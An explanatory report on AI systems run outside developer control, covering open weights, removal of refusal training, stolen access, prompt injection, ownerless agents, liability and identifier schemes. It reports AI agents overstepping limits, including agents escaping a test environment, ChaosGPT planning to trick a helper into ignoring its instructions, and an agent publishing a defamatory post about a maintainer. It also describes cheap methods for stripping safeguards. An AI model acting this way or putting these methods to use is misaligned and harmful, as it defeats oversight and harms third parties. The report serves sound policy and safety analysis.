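# AI systems run by attackers and unaccountable operators outside developer control

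## What does it mean for an AI system to be outside its developer's control?

An AI system is outside its developer's control when the organisation that trained its model cannot see how it is used, limit that use or switch it off. This usually happens legally and openly, when a company publishes a model that anyone may download and run on their own machine. Researchers, businesses and hobbyists do this for good reasons, but criminals, terrorists and hostile governments can do it too, and the company cannot choose who downloads the model. If a thief copied a private model from a company's servers, the company would have no control over that copy either.

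Much of AI safety practice assumes a developer who is present and able to act. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) reviewed an existing set of safety protocols and found that many depend on the developer gating access, monitoring use or rolling back a release. They work for Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes models for download, so the finding does not come from opponents of releasing models this way.

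### Weights, harnesses and agents

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful output. In August 2025, OpenAI published a model in two sizes. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger has 116.8 billion weights in a file of about 61 gigabytes. Training it took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. Copying it takes one large download, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without repeating the training.

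Developers differ in how much access they give the public to their models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, describes a range. The most closed models are unavailable to anyone outside the company. Hosted models are available only through a provider's servers, which people reach through a chat application or an API, a connection that lets other software send requests. Open-weight models have weights that anyone may download, and the most open releases also include the training data and code. People often call any downloadable model "open source", but "open-weight" is more accurate for most of them because their developers don't release the data and training code. The distinction that matters for control is between hosted and open-weight models, whether or not the training data is public.

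A model on its own takes in text and returns text. To act, it needs a harness, which is software that passes its output to tools such as a web browser or a command line, feeds the results back, stores notes as memory, and repeats the process. An agent is a model and harness working through many steps towards a goal. OpenAI trained its two downloadable models to browse the web and run Python code, and supplied basic harnesses for both, so anyone who downloads them has the main parts of an agent.

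Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small amount of data. A hospital might use it to adapt a model to medical notes, or a university to adapt one to a minority language. It can also undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, a safeguard contained in the model's weights. Other safeguards, such as filters that screen requests and answers, monitoring for patterns of abuse, and checks on who holds an account, run on the provider's servers and are not part of a download of the weights.

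The developer is the organisation that trained the model. The operator is the person or group that runs a system and gives it its goals. A shop that builds a customer-service agent on a hosted model is an operator, but the model runs on the developer's machines and the shop must follow the developer's terms. An operator with downloaded weights chooses the machine, the harness and the terms.

### The developer's levers

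A developer can control a hosted model because every request passes through computers that the provider runs. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists four means of control: updating safety filters, revoking access, monitoring usage and shutting the system down. A developer can also make the system refuse requests, both by training the model to decline them and by blocking them before the model processes them.

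| Lever | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Refusal training in the weights, with filters on the servers around them | Refusal training comes with the file, but the holder can train it away; the filters stay behind |
| Monitor | The developer can examine traffic for signs of abuse | The developer sees nothing after the download |
| Suspend an account | The developer can check identities and cut off a user | No account exists |
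| Update | One change reaches every user | Each holder decides whether to install the new version |
| Withdraw | The developer can close the service | Existing copies go on working |

Z.ai's release of its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026 shows the change happening within a few weeks. The company had trained the model to find software vulnerabilities. Its download page, *GLM-5.3*, reports that cyber ability grew faster than the company expected, with scores on tests of exploiting vulnerabilities more than double those of the previous version. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced on 14 August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Selected security partners could use the model in the meantime. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*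 adds that the company kept sensitive exploit features for vetted partners and added safeguards against malicious requests. At this stage Z.ai had every means of control in the table, and could have dropped a partner, tightened a filter or called off the release.

Then Z.ai published the weights. By 2 September, according to noze's company blog post *GLM-5.3*, the full model had been downloaded 94,403 times and a smaller "Flash" version 441,348 times. One person may account for several downloads, but a recall would fail if even one person who intended to misuse the model kept a copy. Z.ai could still publish a safer version and ask people to use it, but it could no longer examine traffic, because the traffic did not pass through its machines, and it had no accounts to suspend.

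The developer did keep one legal control, a condition added to the full model's otherwise permissive licence for businesses that sell access to the model. A court can enforce a condition like that against a company that can be identified and located, but it probably wouldn't deter an anonymous operator who already intends to commit crimes.

Hugging Face and GitHub, where developers commonly publish models, can take a model down, which partly substitutes for the developer withdrawing it. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a significant barrier to casual malicious users. Motivated ones can find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. When OpenAI released its own weights, it also accepted that a determined attacker could fine-tune the models to get past refusals or to do harm directly, and that the company would be unable to add protections or revoke access.

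A developer's controls over a hosted model can still fail. Tse and colleagues point out that customers can sometimes override the model's safety training through the fine-tuning service the provider sells. But a provider that discovers this can fix the problem for everyone at once.

### Attacker-operated systems

An attacker-operated system is an AI system that a hostile operator runs through access or on hardware that the developer cannot control. The definition specifies a hostile operator because many harmless systems are also outside their developer's control. For example, a clinic that runs an open-weight model on its own computers to keep patient records private has also put the model beyond the developer's reach.

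An AI system most plainly leaves its developer's control when others download its weights. Theft of the weights would have the same result, and *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) treats the two alike, since a developer cannot shut down what others build with a leaked model. The two may differ in how far the weights spread. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, suggests that authorities might still intervene if only a limited group held the weights, which is much less plausible after thousands of public downloads. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights.

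Stolen access is a weaker case of losing control. An attacker who uses another customer's login still sends requests to the developer's servers. The developer lacks control only until it notices that the attacker isn't the customer, at which point it can end the session.

This report covers AI systems that are outside their developer's control from the start, which excludes a model that escapes from the company that trained it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) makes the same distinction between people who deliberately deploy self-copying agents and agents that begin copying themselves on their own initiative. Safety researchers usually reserve the phrase "loss of control" for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, whereas an attacker controls the system they run, at least when it starts. The model need not have developed its own goals or learned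 to deceive its makers. A model that follows instructions faithfully serves an attacker best, so research that makes models more obedient to whoever runs them does not protect against attackers and could even help them. The two problems can still occur together, because an attacker may launch an agent and then lose track of it.

Other people may still be able to stop an AI system that is outside its developer's control. A cloud company can shut down a machine it rents to the operator, and the police can seize hardware if they can find it. But the company and the police may not know which model is running.

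### Early history of the idea

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) gave the subject its first broad treatment in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, following a workshop in Oxford in 2017. They excluded accidents and considered only cases where someone deploys or compromises an AI system to undermine the security of others. They worried that an AI system that can do a task once can do it many times, given more computing power or more copies, and that the software spreads fast. Other researchers often reproduced a new algorithm within days or weeks. Together, these properties could make attacks that had needed skilled labour, such as fraudulent emails researched and written for one victim, cheap enough to use against almost anyone.

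The 2018 report also described an early form of hosted control, in which companies sold image recognition and similar services to customers who never saw the underlying system. It asked whether such "central access" could allow wide use while reducing malicious use, and how the arrangement would last as processing power and expertise spread. It predicted that limits on distributing code would never fully work, because compliance would be imperfect and well-resourced groups could resort to espionage. By November 2023, when *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic were offering their leading models through APIs that let them restrict users and apply filters. The paper warned that releasing a model publicly instead has no "undo".

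In April 2023 a user publicly told an AI agent to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality, and set it to run continuously. The agent, which the user named ChaosGPT, was a version of Auto-GPT, a new open-source harness that took a goal from its user, had a model write a plan, divided the plan into tasks, ran web searches, saved notes to files and could start further models as helpers. VICE's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023) described the recording. The agent searched for the most destructive weapons and found the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear device from 1961. It started a helper to research weapons, but the helper kept its replies to peaceful purposes. The agent then generated a plan to trick the helper into ignoring its instructions. When that failed, it went back to web searches. Its only effect on the world by then was two tweets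 from an account with 19 followers.

According to Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet culture, ChaosGPT used OpenAI's official API. OpenAI could therefore have ended it by cancelling the API key, so the most famous early example of an AI system under a destructive operator was not an attacker-operated system. The episode did show that someone would try to use an AI system destructively. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, written soon afterwards, judged that ChaosGPT had neither the intelligence nor the means to do harm. It connected the episode to the "unilateralist's curse", in which many people are able to take a dangerous step and the most reckless of them decides whether it happens.

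Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning researcher, built a longer argument on that point in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* in May 2023. He defines a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. He argues that brains are biological machines, so machines with human-level learning are possible. Such machines would overtake people, because copies can pool what they learn and computers read far faster than humans. Since researchers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, he concludes that a superintelligent system with goals is possible, and that it would be potentially rogue unless its goals reliably protected human well-being.

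Bengio thought the fastest route to a rogue AI was a person who wanted to build one, though much of his essay concerns people who do so by mistake. Hatred and psychosis already lead some people to violence, but the damage is limited because such people are rare and seldom have the means to do harm on a vast scale. A public recipe for a rogue AI would give them the means. Nuclear weapons require enormous capital and expertise, whereas open-source models and falling hardware prices would let "any hacker" write a model's standing instructions, for anything from petty profit to genocide.

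Bengio raises the obvious objection that a system that could be built may never be. The reply is that several different routes lead to it and only one has to succeed. This is persuasive evidence that someone would be willing to try, and ChaosGPT had just provided an example. It leaves open whether AI will become capable enough. Bengio wrote plainly that the AI of 2023 was not powerful enough for the worst cases, though the less severe ones, fraud and disinformation, never required superintelligence.

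ChaosGPT needed OpenAI's API to function, but agents no longer have to depend on a developer's servers. The larger of OpenAI's downloadable models fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, which cloud companies rent by the hour. In August 2026, Nvidia released a model for long-running agents that also fits on one such processor. Kahawatungu's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* (2026) reports that a compressed version can run on a high-end gaming card. A later and larger Nvidia model, described in UA.News' *Nvidia unveils Nemotron 3.5 models for AI agents and PCs*, handles web browsing and multi-step tasks on a desktop computer. These models are well short of the strongest systems, though Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open-weight models only about four months behind closed ones on long tasks.

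The most capable downloadable models still need more than a gaming card. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up about 1.5 terabytes, so it takes nineteen 80-gigabyte processors just to load the model. Compression reduces the number of processors needed. Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the very largest open-weight models will, for now, be concentrated among well-resourced groups, because serving and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and skill.

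## How does this differ from misuse of a hosted model?

Fraudsters can use either a hosted chatbot or a downloaded model to write scam emails, with the same aim and possibly the same damage. The chatbot's provider can stop them from misusing it, but nobody else can stop them if they run a downloaded model themselves.

Two other kinds of failure can look much the same to a victim. An outsider can hijack an honest operator's agent by planting text where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. A developer interviewed for *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) described adversaries flooding an agent's Twitter feed with posts about a cryptocurrency token until the agent treated the token as its own.

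An AI system might also escape on its own initiative. OpenAI's agents partly did so when they exploited flaws in the company's internal testing environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's networks without anyone's approval. The policy writer Dean Ball notes in Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* that the agents' weights never left OpenAI's hardware, so someone could still have unplugged them. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, judged in June that AI systems had not yet fully demonstrated the abilities needed to escape and gather resources for themselves, but were rapidly getting closer.

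| | User misusing a hosted model | Attacker-operated system | Agent hijacked through planted text | AI that escapes on its own initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The user | The hostile operator | An honest operator at first, then whoever planted the text | The AI system, by departing from what people intended |
| Who can observe it? | The provider | The operator, and to some extent any company that rents out the machine | The operator, and the provider if the model is hosted | The developer while the weights stay on its machines; after that, hosting companies and victims see traces |
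| Who can refuse? | The model, through its training, and the provider, through filters and bans | The model, until the operator trains the refusals away | The model, if it recognises the planted text, and the operator, by limiting what the agent may do | Companies that sell computing or other services, if they know what they are dealing with |
| Who can switch it off? | The provider | The operator, or a hosting company or police force that finds the machine | The operator, and the provider if the model is hosted | The developer at first; later, whoever controls the machines it runs on |
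| Who answers for the harm? | The user, and perhaps the provider | The operator, if anyone can identify and reach them | The attacker, though victims may also pursue the operator | Probably the developer, though the law is unsettled |

How much outsiders can observe depends on where the system runs. Bollinger and colleagues compared arrangements ranging from agents in the cloud to agents entirely on an operator's own hardware, and found that outsiders see less as more of the system runs on that hardware. An attacker who rents a server leaves traces with the hosting company, which an attacker with a powerful computer at home can avoid.

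### Obedience and refusal

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend, and it matters whose goals those are. Aligning a model with its operator protects an honest operator, because the model should be harder to hijack with planted text and less likely to take up a goal of its own. Neither benefit helps the victims of a hostile operator, because an agent that stays on task more reliably will also carry out a long fraud more reliably.

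Developers can instead train a model to keep to certain limits whoever gives the orders. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) expect that an agent with strong legal and ethical constraints would turn to crime less often, even when crime paid better, though they say this would reduce the risk, not remove it. Their argument applies best to an agent that drifts into crime while looking for income. It applies less well when a hostile operator has already decided on the crime, because the operator can choose a model without those limits or alter one to remove them.

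Refusal training therefore works only while the refusals stay in place. Hu and colleagues cite research in which a few hours of fine-tuning removed an open-weight model's safeguards entirely. That is little work for someone who knows how to do it, though the safeguards may still stop a person who runs the model unmodified. Even intact refusals depend on the model recognising a harmful request. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), an attack agent that Symantec captured presented credential theft to commercial models as ordinary development work.

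A developer that completely solved alignment would have solved it only for its own models. Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that no one can impose a solution on every AI company on Earth, so people should expect capable, poorly aligned agents to exist alongside well-aligned ones.

### Stolen access and abandoned agents

Some attackers run their agents on other people's models. They search the internet for exposed connections to a model, or steal the keys that customers use to reach a commercial one, a practice security researchers call "LLMjacking". Infosecurity Magazine reports that this shifts the cost to the victim, hides the attacker's identity and avoids account bans.

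An attacker who uses a stolen key to a commercial model is misusing a hosted model under the victim's account. The provider keeps its usual controls, but its records point to the victim. The victim loses the account, and the attacker moves on to another key.

If the exposed model runs on a business's own server, the developer cannot see how it is used. The business can switch the model off but doesn't know that it needs to. Until it finds out, the situation is close to an attacker running the system, except that an attacker who can only send requests cannot retrain the model, so any refusals the business left in place remain.

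An operator might also give an agent a destructive goal and then give up control of it, by destroying the passwords or walking away. The agent starts as an attacker-operated system and becomes as hard to switch off as an escaped one, even though the model has not disobeyed anyone. Training the model to follow instructions more faithfully would make it more likely to keep pursuing the goal, and arresting the operator would punish the person responsible but would not stop the agent.

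Qu and colleagues call this mode of operation "launch-and-detach". Ball reports meeting people, some of them well resourced, who intend to release swarms of independent agents in this way. Some see it as performance art, and others are convinced that computation can never be unsafe. Whether a released agent could copy itself and survive is a separate technical question.

### Operators nobody can hold to account

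An operator can cause harm without being hostile, as a case from February 2026 shows. A GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) wrote that the proposal was clearly AI-generated and answered a request labelled as a good first task for newcomers. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer matplotlib maintainer, closed the proposal because the project requires a human to take part in new contributions. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh by name and linked to it in its reply.

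The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* dates the operator's anonymous statement to the middle of that month. The operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reports that the agent had its own accounts and ran on a virtual machine in OpenClaw, a harness for long-running agents. The operator sent it messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The agent's personality file described it as a programming "God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right. The file contained none of the usual tricks for getting past a model's safeguards.

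The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. Shambaugh compiled a record of the agent's activity, which showed that it worked day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours in. He estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without instruction or review, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI. The record makes it unlikely that a human wrote the post, but it can't show whether the operator directed or approved it, because it doesn't include the operator's private messages to the agent.

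The operator could have stopped MJ Rathbun at any time, GitHub could have suspended the account, and the model providers could have cut off access. But the operator switched among several providers, so none of them saw everything the agent was doing. The operator kept the agent running for six days after the post, and it went quiet on GitHub only after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down. A hosted model can be controlled only if someone is watching and has a reason to act, and splitting the work among providers makes both less likely.

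The harm was modest but real, since about a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side. He argues that it makes little difference whether a person directed the attack, because personal harassment is now easy to carry out and hard to trace either way. This is true for the victim, but the distinction matters more when choosing a remedy, because a rule that would make a careless hobbyist more careful may have no effect on a deliberate harasser.

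Other operators are out of reach because of where they are. Hu and colleagues list this among four ways ordinary law can fail against agents on decentralised networks. No single country's law fully covers a global network, and the technology is hard to control from outside. The authorities may be able to punish the person who launched an agent but not stop the agent, and nobody can sue or prosecute the agent itself because it is not a legal person. An attacker can exploit the first of these problems with just an ordinary server in an uncooperative country.

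An operator may also be absent altogether. Qu and colleagues define a "self-sovereign agent" as one that can pay for its own operation and continue without human help, and they describe four levels on the way there. At the first level, a person supplies the accounts, computers and money, and can stop the agent by withdrawing them. At the second, the agent holds its own funds and expects to earn at least as much as it spends:

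E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over a period such as a week. The costs are for running the model, using outside tools, renting servers, paying transaction fees and repeating failed work. A hosting company can still stop a second-level agent by shutting down its machine, however much money the agent has. A third-level agent can move to new machines, and a fourth-level agent can also revise its own methods as conditions change.

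In April 2026, Qu and colleagues knew of no agent at the fourth level. They cited a test of freelance jobs in which a leading agent succeeded 2.5% of the time, and an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. The freelance result dates from 2025, and agents have improved since. Ball thinks today's best systems may already have all the abilities on the list. An agent with those abilities might still not make a steady profit, though one that steals its computing power has lower costs to cover.

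Some developers deliberately remove human control over an agent. They place its cryptographic keys in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot inspect, and rent computing power from a network of strangers who take payment in cryptocurrency. Hu and colleagues interviewed thirteen people with experience of such agents, studied ten recorded talks, and found that the main motive was trust. Keeping the keys out of human hands prevents people from stealing the investors' money, but it also prevents them from stopping the agent unless someone builds in an off switch.

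Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, ask who would answer for the harm at each layer of this arrangement. The cable company carries traffic without examining its purpose. The people who process blockchain transactions follow the network's rules and don't judge what each payment is for. Neither the computer's owner nor the manufacturer can see into the sealed processor. Each has a reasonable excuse, and the agent cannot be a defendant.

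*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) considers what happens when the owner of such an agent dies, and calls the agents left running "feralized". Most owners deploy these agents to make money, so an agent could lose its owner without anyone having meant to release it. The paper cites The DAO, a program on a public blockchain that went wrong in 2016. Halting it required a disputed change to the entire network.

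Present-day agents are easier to stop than these descriptions suggest. A developer told Hu and colleagues that Spore.fun, a platform whose agents can create new agents, has a kill switch that stops an agent if its market value falls for two weeks. Hu and Rong, however, treat Spore.fun as close to the extreme because they say even its developers cannot shut an agent down. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own cryptocurrency wallet, became famous through an account that the social media platform could have suspended. Another interviewee said that most such agents collapse when someone cuts off their data or their access to a model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) similarly objects to the industry's advertising because a wallet lets an agent pay its bills but does not prevent whoever runs the model or the servers from turning it off. This evidence suggests that some agents already have no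 accountable owner, but that unstoppable agents are still mostly an aspiration.

### Making operators liable

One proposed remedy is to make operators liable for harm their agents cause. Srinivasan (2026) describes AB 316, a California law in effect since January 2026, which prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. MJ Rathbun's operator could not use that argument in a case under the law. The law firm Baker McKenzie points out that defendants keep other defences, including that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. A company that published a model's weights could presumably still argue that someone else's later changes caused the harm.

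A proposed federal law would go further. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. The act could make both the builders of agents and the businesses that run them civilly and criminally liable if the agents hack something. Meanwhile, one large provider has updated its terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

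These rules give an identifiable business a good reason to supervise its agents, and might have persuaded MJ Rathbun's operator to read a blog post before it was published. They do much less to deter an attacker, who already risks prison for fraud or hacking. Qu and colleagues expect that legal risk may not deter people who act from malice, ideology or curiosity, especially when an agent costs little to launch. Srinivasan observes that the debate about liability assumes a known developer, a known business that deploys the system and a known user. If an agent relies on hosted models, a court might find the operator by demanding account records from the providers, but such records may not exist if the operator runs downloaded weights.

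When an agent has no reachable owner, Qu and colleagues suggest going after its money. A court could freeze or seize the agent's funds, and the law could require it to carry insurance or post a bond. People who helped deploy it or profited from it would remain liable, so that nobody could use the agent to avoid responsibility. But they acknowledge that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the network level. Seizure would probably work only when the money passed through an exchange or another company that obeys court orders, and an insurance requirement would affect only those willing to comply.

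Haykel (2025), in *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net*, considers no-fault compensation, which pays victims quickly without first establishing who was to blame. Such a fund could help someone whose attacker is never found, but it would not help find the attacker or give them a reason to stop.

### Giving agents identifiers

Another remedy, when nobody knows whose agent is acting, is to label the agents. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier, linked to information that others could consult before dealing with that instance. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), investigators could use such identifiers after an incident to connect an agent's actions across different services and act against that agent alone. Hu and colleagues discuss a version called "Know Your Agent", in which agents build up a reputation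 and a computing network can restrict those with a bad record.

Ball proposes that most agents carry an identifier that can be traced to a human, and that ownerless agents have identifiers of their own. Services could then block criminal ownerless agents and freeze their assets, while letting lawful ones work. Ball opposes banning ownerless agents outright, arguing that agents with no legal way to earn money would turn to crime. That reasoning may hold for an agent that needs an income, but it doesn't apply to one whose operator launched it to do damage.

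Governments have begun to act on the idea. ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous* describes a bill that would let each person register a code for an agent acting on their behalf, with a limit of one agent at first. Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital government, objected that registration achieves nothing unless the agent has a secure way to prove its identity. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* reports that China plans a national standard with a single identity system for all AI agents. In late 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to tell whether such schemes would work at scale.

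An attacker will not register, so identifiers can only help if other people refuse to deal with agents that lack one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that this is practical for services that expect only agents, and harder for those that also serve people. A cloud company could demand proof of identity before renting out a large amount of computing power, and Ball thinks it should. This is harder for a site like GitHub, where an agent can open an account as though it were a person. Requiring everyone to prove their identity would prevent that, but it would also restrict anonymous speech, which Ball wants to protect. A possible compromise is a system that confirms a user is human without revealing who they are.

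Criminals can also steal identifiers, just as they steal access to models, and the trail would then lead to another victim. An agent that breaks into a hospital's network through a software flaw doesn't seek the hospital's agreement first, so the hospital has no chance to check for an identifier.

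## What systems can attackers obtain, and how capable are they?

An attacker who ignores registration and identity checks still needs a model. The simplest way to get one is to download open weights, or a copy with the safeguards already removed. An attacker might also steal a company's private weights, use a stolen account or train a new model.

| Route | Cost | Main obstacle | What the attacker gets |
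|---|---|---|---|
| Download open weights | The file is free | Hardware, for the largest models | A model some months behind the best closed ones, with its refusal training in place |
| Download an altered copy | The file is free | Trusting whoever altered it | The same model with most refusals gone |
| Steal private weights | Unknown, probably high | The company's security, then hardware | Possibly one of the best models, without the filters around it |
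| Steal access | Low, because the victim pays for use | The provider's filters and its power to cancel the account | One of the best public models, with safeguards on |
| Train a model | Millions of dollars or more | Chips, money and skilled staff | Whatever the attacker can afford to build |
| Distil a model from a better one | Less than training from nothing | The better model's provider may block or notice the copying | A partial imitation of the better model |

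### Downloaded models and their safeguards

Downloads are so common that one more attracts no attention. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts downloads of the larger of OpenAI's two models at over 3 million a month from Hugging Face alone.

Attackers who want help with hacking may not need to alter the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that safeguards barely slowed its work on two Chinese open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. The security company Irregular gave Z.ai's GLM-5.3 thirteen attack scenarios, and the model refused none of them, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight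 AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). AISI's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rated the safeguards of the previous version, GLM-5.2, as mixed overall, but they allowed the model to help develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws (CAISI, 2026).

When a model does refuse, attackers can remove its refusals cheaply. Experiments collected in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) had already shown this before 2025. One team undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, then a leading open-weight model, for less than $200 of computing. Another team needed only about 100 training examples. A third found that fine-tuning on harmless data could also weaken refusals, so a business might damage a model's safeguards unintentionally.

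Refusals have not proved much harder to weaken in more recent models. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic weakened GLM-5.3's refusals with a technique called "abliteration", and that the model could still perform most of its normal tasks. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's. But AISI also describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights.

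Most attackers don't even need to do this work themselves. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and have shared some models tuned for malicious tasks. An attacker who downloads one has to trust the people who modified it, and they warn that when many people handle a model, any of them can add a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input.

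Removing refusals makes a model willing to use what it already knows but doesn't teach it anything new, so some researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data instead. This has worked better than refusal training in some fields. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering the data greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons and made it harder to teach them those topics with a few examples. One filtering method used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, though it also discarded many harmless documents.

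However, an attempt at filtering on OpenAI's downloadable models was ineffective. Filtering may also be a poor way to prevent hacking, because a model that can't recognise an exploitable flaw is less useful to the people trying to fix it. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that the realistic aim is to make doing so laborious. Some developers fine-tune their own models for malicious use before release to see how much an attacker would gain.

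### Stolen weights and stolen accounts

The best-known leak of model weights involved Meta's first LLaMA model. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to them on the message board 4chan, and anyone could then download the model. The weights leaked after Meta shared them, not through a break-in at the company. This showed that sharing weights with an approved group is risky, because every recipient holds a complete copy and a single careless or disloyal one can leak it.

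Nobody knows what it would cost to steal a leading closed model, because no confirmed theft has revealed the price. The size of the file is an obstacle. Copying a 1.5-terabyte file like GLM-5.3's over a network would take around four hours at 100 megabytes a second and more than two weeks at one megabyte a second. A company that limits how fast data can leave its servers therefore has more time to notice a theft, but the limit would not stop an employee who can carry a disk out of the building.

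Someone who stole a closed model would gain more than someone who downloads an open-weight one. The stolen copy would come without the provider's filters. AISI and CAISI sometimes test closed American models with those filters switched off to measure the most the models can do, and a thief with enough hardware could run something close to the version they test.

Someone who steals an account gets the same model with the filters on, at the victim's expense. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 at list prices with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Because the provider's usual controls still apply, closed models' high scores in tests without safeguards overstate what a stolen account provides.

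### Training and distilling a model

Training a capable model from scratch is beyond most criminals. Training the larger of OpenAI's downloadable models took the equivalent of 240 H100 chips running for a year. Zhang puts the price at roughly $40,000 per chip, so buying them would cost about $9.6 million, before electricity and staff. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 13 times as much computing to train as that downloadable model, and xAI's Grok 4 about 100 times as much, though it labels both estimates speculative. A government could afford this, but a fraud gang would do better to download an existing model.

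Distillation, which means training a model to imitate a better model's answers, is a cheaper way to improve it. US officials and researchers suspect that some Chinese companies have done this with American models, which would help explain how quickly they have caught up. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry thought GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, did not respond to Axios. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios made a similar accusation against the Chinese company Moonshot AI over its Kimi K3 model.

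Kimi K3 did much better on general tests than on hacking tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could be the reason. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have few examples of that skill to learn from. If this is right, the safeguards on a hosted model also limit what others can copy from it. The explanation fits the scores but does not prove the accusation that Moonshot distilled Claude, since Moonshot may have put less effort into training it to hack.

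Instead of copying an American model, a developer can also close the gap by having its own model practise cyber tasks, which no filter on an American model can prevent. Axios reports that Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise such tasks in controlled environments.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best models are closed, so most attackers who want full control of a model must use a less capable one. Researchers measure this gap as the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. AISI and CAISI have estimated the lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports the organisation's own estimates, an earlier one for general ability and a later one for hacking. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* summarises a further study, which compared models by the length of attack task they could complete.

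| Source | Open-weight model | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best available each day from January to May | General index | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 narrow cyber tasks | 5 months |
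| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ability | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Overall ability | About 8 months |
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | GLM-5 | Length of attack tasks | 5.7 months |

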